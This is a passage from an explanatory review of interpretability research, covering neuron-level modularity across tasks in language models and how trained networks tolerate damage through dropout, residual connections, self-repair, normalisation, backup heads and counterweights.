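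The wider claim is less secure, since the two cases aren't fully independent. Language models learn from text that people wrote, in which grammar, arithmetic and social life already follow different patterns. The six models also have similar designs and learned from similar text, so they count for much less than six separate confirmations. The researchers chose the tasks to fit four known brain networks, then set the clustering algorithm to produce four groups. The good match shows that the models' neurons follow this division, but a different set of tasks might have revealed other divisions that cut across it. Han and colleagues acknowledge that many of these tasks haven't been tested directly in the brain.

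Convergence also doesn't establish why the property arose. The researchers suggest that separate neurons prevent interference when a model needs several abilities at once, or when learning one would disrupt another. Predicting the end of a detective novel, for example, may take logic, physics and an understanding of motives. Their experiments don't test whether training selects for modularity for this reason.

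The four-function experiment by Qian and colleagues counts against the simplest version of this idea, since networks trained without noise mixed the signals but still computed all four functions at once with low error. Interference may matter more when a model has less spare capacity or learns its skills at different times. To test this, researchers would have to vary capacity and the timing of learning, and measure both the loss and how well the network separates the signals. Han and colleagues leave the relationship between modularity and performance to future work.

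### Overlap before training

A month later, Li and Li (2026), in *Pre-carved Niches*, trained Pythia-410M, a 410-million-parameter language model, from random weights. They used attribution patching to measure its neurons on 14 tasks, both before training and at every step. Two of the tasks already shared many neurons before the first update. Both require a noun that agrees with a word such as "that" or "those", but one uses regular nouns ("boy", "boys") and the other irregular ones ("axis", "axes").

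Li and Li selected the top 1% of neurons for each task, or 983 neurons, and measured overlap as the fraction of these that two tasks shared. At step 0, the overlap for these two tasks was 0.153, or about 150 neurons, compared with 0.01 expected by chance. A third task, which inserted an adjective before the noun, as in "this bad dish", had an overlap of only about 0.03 with the other two. Li and Li use a baseline of 0.042, the average overlap after one step for the two pairs that include the third task, so the first pair began at about 3.6 times the baseline.

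The figure of 0.153 isn't directly comparable with the main results of Han and colleagues, who used the top 0.1% and divided by the number of neurons in at least one of the two sets. Their formula would turn it into about 8%. At a cut-off of 1%, the six large models had an average overlap of 9.8% within domains. But Li and Li's two tasks are nearly identical, while the average for the large models includes quite different tasks, so the similar figures don't show that most of the overlap in those models existed before training.

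Shared words probably explain much of the early overlap. Around 40% of the selected neurons for the two similar tasks were in the first layer. In Pythia models, first-layer neurons receive only the word at their own position. The prompt ends with "that" or "those" in both tasks, so switching between these words changes the neurons' input in the same way. When an adjective follows "that" or "those", both versions of the prompt end with the same adjective, so the first-layer scores should be exactly zero, as Li and Li found. They leave the cause open, partly because inserting a random word did not have this effect. The explanation could still hold if the inserted word differed between the two prompts.

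Training then raised the overlap a lot, mostly in two jumps. In one run, the overlap stayed between 0.13 and 0.16 for 17 steps, rose by 0.067 at step 19, fluctuated, and rose by another 0.154 at step 80. By step 85 it was 0.54. The other run had similar jumps at steps 23 to 25 and at step 75. The learning rate rose throughout, and no run held it constant, so its role is uncertain. Li and Li also alternated between two sets of measurements from step to step, which created an artificial repeating pattern in the data and makes the exact size of a one-step jump less reliable.

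The tasks about physical objects showed no lasting separation from the others, and the model had hardly begun to learn them. This agrees with the GPT-2 result, since the separation again appeared only where the model was improving or already capable. But the evidence comes from two runs of one small model. The runs differed in numerical precision and perhaps in other settings, and the longer one lasted only 165 steps (about 350 million tokens).

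### What an untrained baseline changes

Without comparing against an untrained network, researchers may attribute structure to training when it came from the architecture, the data or the measuring method. For Li and Li's two tasks, the overlap rose from 0.15 before training to 0.54 after, so training accounts for most of the final overlap but not all of it.

The increase also doesn't establish that training selects for shared neurons, because sharing could be a byproduct of learning useful features. Two tasks that both depend on distinguishing "that" from "those" will come to share neurons as the model learns the distinction, whether or not sharing lowers the loss.

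Early structure also does not necessarily survive training. For each of the three noun tasks, only about 10% to 22% of the neurons selected at step 85 had also been selected at step 1. The name "pre-carved" therefore fits the pattern of overlap between tasks better than the neurons, because training replaced most of them.

Han and colleagues did not report an untrained baseline. GPT-2 can't serve as one because it is a trained model, and it is also much smaller. A suitable baseline would use the same 46 tasks and the same six architectures with random weights. If tasks in the same domain already overlapped more than tasks in different domains, that difference would have to be subtracted from the one measured in the trained models. The drops in accuracy are less open to this objection because an untrained model has no ability to lose, but like the overlap, they don't show whether separation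 lowers the loss.

### Why some networks look modular and others do not

These results seem to conflict with the earlier finding that gradient descent often misses modular solutions. The 2023 survey *Modularity in Deep Learning* likewise cites evidence that ordinary end-to-end training isn't enough to make modules specialise well. Much of the disagreement arises because the studies measured different things.

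Han and colleagues measured the function of a tiny fraction of each model's neurons and did not examine the wiring. A network could have 1% of its neurons divided perfectly between four domains and the other 99% serving all of them. If the specialised neurons had the largest effects, the top 0.1% for different domains would hardly overlap. A clustering algorithm would also be correct in finding the network almost undivided, because nearly all the connections would belong to shared neurons.

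The studies also set different standards for modularity. Qian and colleagues counted a network as modular only if its signals followed separate paths, so a network that mixed them in early layers failed. Han and colleagues tested whether overlap was lower across domains than within them, which allows much sharing. Csordás and colleagues also looked for reuse and found little.

Structure and function are nevertheless related. The survey describes experiments in which restricting the connections between two modules made them specialise, and Hod and colleagues found that clusters based only on the weights were important more often than chance would predict. This evidence comes from image classifiers and small networks. Han and colleagues did not measure whether the neurons they identified are more strongly connected to each other than to the rest of the model.

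## How trained networks withstand damage to their parts

Researchers who disable part of a network to find out what that part does often find that the network keeps working. Some networks were exposed to similar damage during training, so training favored tolerance to it. Many others tolerate damage without such exposure, and it is less clear why.

### Dropout

*Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012) used dropout to improve generalisation, switching off a random half of the neurons for each training example. This was meant to prevent co-adaptation, in which a neuron is useful only together with several particular others. *Pruning-induced phases in fully-connected neural networks* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that detects vertical lines and a neighbour that relies on it to recognise the digit 1. If dropout sometimes switches off the first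 neuron, other neurons have to learn to detect vertical lines too.

A short calculation shows how this affects the loss. Suppose that several neurons contribute amounts cⱼ to an output that should equal 1, and that these amounts add up to 1. Dropout switches off each neuron with probability p and divides the remaining contributions by 1 − p, which keeps the average output the same. The expected squared error is

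p/(1 − p) × Σ cⱼ²

When dropout removes each neuron with probability 1/2, a network that relies on one neuron for its whole output has an expected loss of 1, while a network that splits the output equally among ten neurons has an expected loss of 0.1. Without dropout, both have zero loss. If one active neuron later fails, the first network loses its whole output and the second loses a tenth. Training with dropout therefore selects for damage tolerance, even when engineers use it only to improve generalisation.

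Selection for small weights can also produce damage tolerance as a byproduct. *A Selective Overview of Deep Learning* (2019) notes that dropout in linear regression is equivalent to a penalty on the squared weights. In the example, a penalty on the squared contributions would also favour ten neurons over one.

Many recent language models don't appear to use dropout. *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (2025) notes that no dropout is reported for open models such as LLaMA. The paper compares versions of one BERT and two Pythia models trained with dropout rates of 0%, 10% and 30%, and the versions without dropout were the most capable.

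### Deleting and swapping layers

Most language models are transformers, which have residual connections. Each token has a list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer reads this list and adds its output to it. Deleting a layer leaves out one addition, but the later layers still receive everything the earlier ones added. In a network without residual connections, each layer replaces its input, so deleting one gives the next layer a kind of input it wasn't trained to use.

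*Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (2016) tested the effect of deleting layers from networks trained on CIFAR-10. Deleting any single layer from a VGG network, which has no residual connections, reduced its accuracy to chance. Deleting a block from a 110-layer residual network usually had little effect, even though the network had been trained without stochastic depth, a method that randomly skips layers. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) deleted layers from transformers and found that only the first was crucial.

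Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, without retraining. The models kept 72% to 95% of their prediction accuracy. That range can't include changes to the first layer, because deleting or swapping it was catastrophic. Swapping the last two layers was also catastrophic in Pythia, but not in GPT-2. In the middle of the models, swapping two layers did less harm than deleting one, which suggests that the order of some operations matters little.

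GPT-2 withstood layer deletion better than Pythia. Lad and colleagues suspect that training with dropout made GPT-2's layers more redundant. But GPT-2 also has fewer parameters per layer. Its largest version has 1.5 billion parameters in 48 layers, while a Pythia model of nearly the same size has 24 layers, so deleting one layer removes about twice as much of the Pythia model. A fairer test would delete the same layers from models that differ only in dropout, such as those trained for *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*.

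Tolerance also depends on the test. *Llama SLayer 8B* (2024) reports that Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B scored zero on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, and HumanEval, a programming test, after layers were deleted or inserted. A damaged model can fail such tests even if it still gets most individual tokens right. If it has a 95% chance of getting each token right, and its errors are independent, it will get an entire 100-token answer right only 0.6% of the time.

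### Compensation by later layers

Removing a layer may do little harm because the layer contributed little, or because later layers compensate. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) distinguished these cases in a 32-layer, seven-billion-parameter version of the language model Chinchilla. This model was trained without dropout or stochastic depth.

One study measured each layer's effect on the score of the model's top-ranked next token in two ways. The direct effect is the amount the layer's own output adds to the score, with every other layer held fixed. To measure the total effect, the researchers replaced the layer's output with its output on a different prompt and let the later layers respond. They expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct one, since the replacement could also disrupt later layers, but it was usually smaller across 1,209 factual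 prompts.

The later layers had compensated in two ways. Some attention layers, which bring in information from earlier tokens, raised the preferred token's score more than before. Some late MLP layers, which process each token separately, normally lowered that score but now lowered it less. Compensation was strongest for middle layers, where the two responses together restored about 70% of the loss. Removing a middle attention layer that adds 2 points to the score would therefore lower the score by about 0.6.

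Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair. An earlier study of GPT-2 suggested that dropout causes it. The Chinchilla result shows that self-repair can occur without dropout, although dropout may still strengthen it.

Rushing and Nanda (*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, 2024) studied individual attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer, on ordinary text from the models' training data. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's score minus the change in the head's direct effect. If removing a head takes away a direct effect of 0.5 but the score falls by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3.

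Researchers found self-repair after removing attention heads in several model families, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes the model's score rose when they removed a useful head. In the MLP layers, a few neurons often did much of the repair, but these neurons differed between prompts. Many of them normally opposed the head's effect. If a head adds 1 to the score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3. This looks like repair, although no other component has taken over the head's work.

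### Repair by normalisation

Some self-repair requires no response from other heads or neurons. Before a model calculates its scores, it divides the residual stream by a number S that grows with the stream's size. Removing a head usually shrinks the stream, so S falls to a smaller value S′ and everything that remains counts for more. If the head is in the last layer and nothing else responds, the change in a token's score is

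(S/S′ − 1) × (original score) + (S/S′) × (change in direct effect)

If the original score is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02, then the score changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31. Normalisation alone therefore makes up for 0.19 of the missing 0.5.

Rushing and Nanda estimated that normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but treat this figure as a rough indication. They first assumed that self-repair was purposeful, but warn that much of it may be a byproduct of how researchers disturb the models.

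### Backups and counterweights in recent studies

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, re-examined the best-known case of self-repair in the smallest GPT-2. The prompt mentions two people, one of whom gives something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. Much of its ability to do this comes from three attention heads. When Gong and colleagues removed them, the right name's lead over the other name fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Holding the backups at their original outputs lowered the lead by a further 0.57, so the change in their outputs accounts for some of the repair.

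The backups' response grew gradually as Gong and colleagues removed more of the main heads. They looked for backups elsewhere by searching for heads whose importance grows after others are removed. In 11 of 12 further tests, the heads whose importance grew most also tended to contribute more to the repair, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found a different source of compensation in five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2. In these models, each layer in roughly the first two-thirds of the network tends to partly reverse the previous layer's output. When the researchers doubled a layer's output, the next layer opposed it more strongly, and when they removed the output, the next layer often added something in the same direction as what was missing.

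These corrections are learned. In OLMo 7B, they were not visible after 5% of training, but appeared by 21% and then grew stronger. Patrawala and colleagues found none in GPT-2 or Phi, and suggest that dropout in those designs may be the reason. GPT-2 does show self-repair, so corrections between neighbouring layers can't be the only source of self-repair.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, tested whether a backup switches on when its input fails or responds in proportion to it all along. They used four open models with seven to nine billion parameters, which had to judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers varied the signal in these neurons, λ, from its normal value of 1, through 0, where it no longer distinguished true from false, to −1, its value for the opposite verdict.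 They modelled a later component's contribution to the verdict as

E(λ) = own + γλ

where "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the signal and γ is the strength of the response. If own is −0.1 and γ is −0.4, the component contributes −0.5 in the intact model, −0.1 when the signal is gone and +0.3 when it is reversed. Ahmad and colleagues call a component with a negative γ a counterweight.

Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later components and found that 68 had a γ reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights. Lines fitted at three values of λ also predicted the contributions at values in between fairly well. A backup that seems to switch on after damage can therefore be a steady response that was already present in the intact model. The gradual response of the GPT-2 backups fits this account. On the same task, seven of the ten heads that the researchers could test followed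 the formula, all as counterweights. But the main experiments cover a single task, and the researchers chose components whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth, so the proportion of counterweights may not be typical.

### Separating the explanations

Normalisation contributes to self-repair but doesn't explain most of it. It is the easiest explanation to test, because researchers can hold S fixed while they remove a part. When Gong and colleagues did this, the GPT-2 backups kept about 80% of their growth in importance. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked to normalisation. Their figure may be lower than Rushing and Nanda's partly because they replaced a neuron's signal with its opposite, which doesn't necessarily shrink the residual stream.

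Residual connections can explain why deleting a layer does limited harm. *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation* (2016) proposes that the early layers of a residual network make a rough estimate and later layers refine it in small steps. The best test would compare networks that differ only in these connections. The comparison with VGG comes close, but the residual network was also much deeper, so each deletion removed a smaller share of it. Lad and colleagues suggest the same explanation for transformers, but they didn't train one without the connections. Such a transformer might train poorly, since engineers introduced residual connections to make deep networks trainable. The connections also don't explain why later layers change their outputs after damage.

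A network with spare capacity may have layers that it hardly needs. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) reports that models underuse their depth across different sizes, training methods and task demands. Lad and colleagues found that models with more layers were more robust, but they removed one layer at a time from existing models, and one layer is 8% of a 12-layer model and only 2% of a 48-layer one. Their results therefore don't show whether spare capacity made the deeper models more robust. To test that, researchers would have to train models of several sizes on the same data and remove the same share of each.

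Redundancy could also lower the training loss in an undamaged network. If two heads estimate the same quantity with independent errors of equal size, their average has half the expected squared error of either one. Training would then select for accuracy, and tolerance of losing a head would be a byproduct. Rushing and Nanda found that on some other text, GPT-2's backup heads do the same work as the main heads, so the backup heads are useful in the intact model.

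Counterweights need a different explanation, because they oppose the right answer. They might keep the model from being overconfident, which would lower the loss on tokens it gets wrong. To test this, researchers could hold a counterweight at its average output, leave the rest of the model intact and measure the loss on ordinary text. Ahmad and colleagues measured effects on the true-or-false verdict instead. To test the corrections between layers, Patrawala and colleagues propose changing the architecture so that fewer corrections develop. If the loss then falls, the corrections were probably a drawback of the old architecture.

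Training might still select for damage tolerance itself. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that gradient descent occasionally breaks parts of a network, so even training without dropout includes some "natural dropout". They did not test this. One test would be to train the same model at several learning rates and compare self-repair between versions with the same loss, since smaller steps should break fewer parts.
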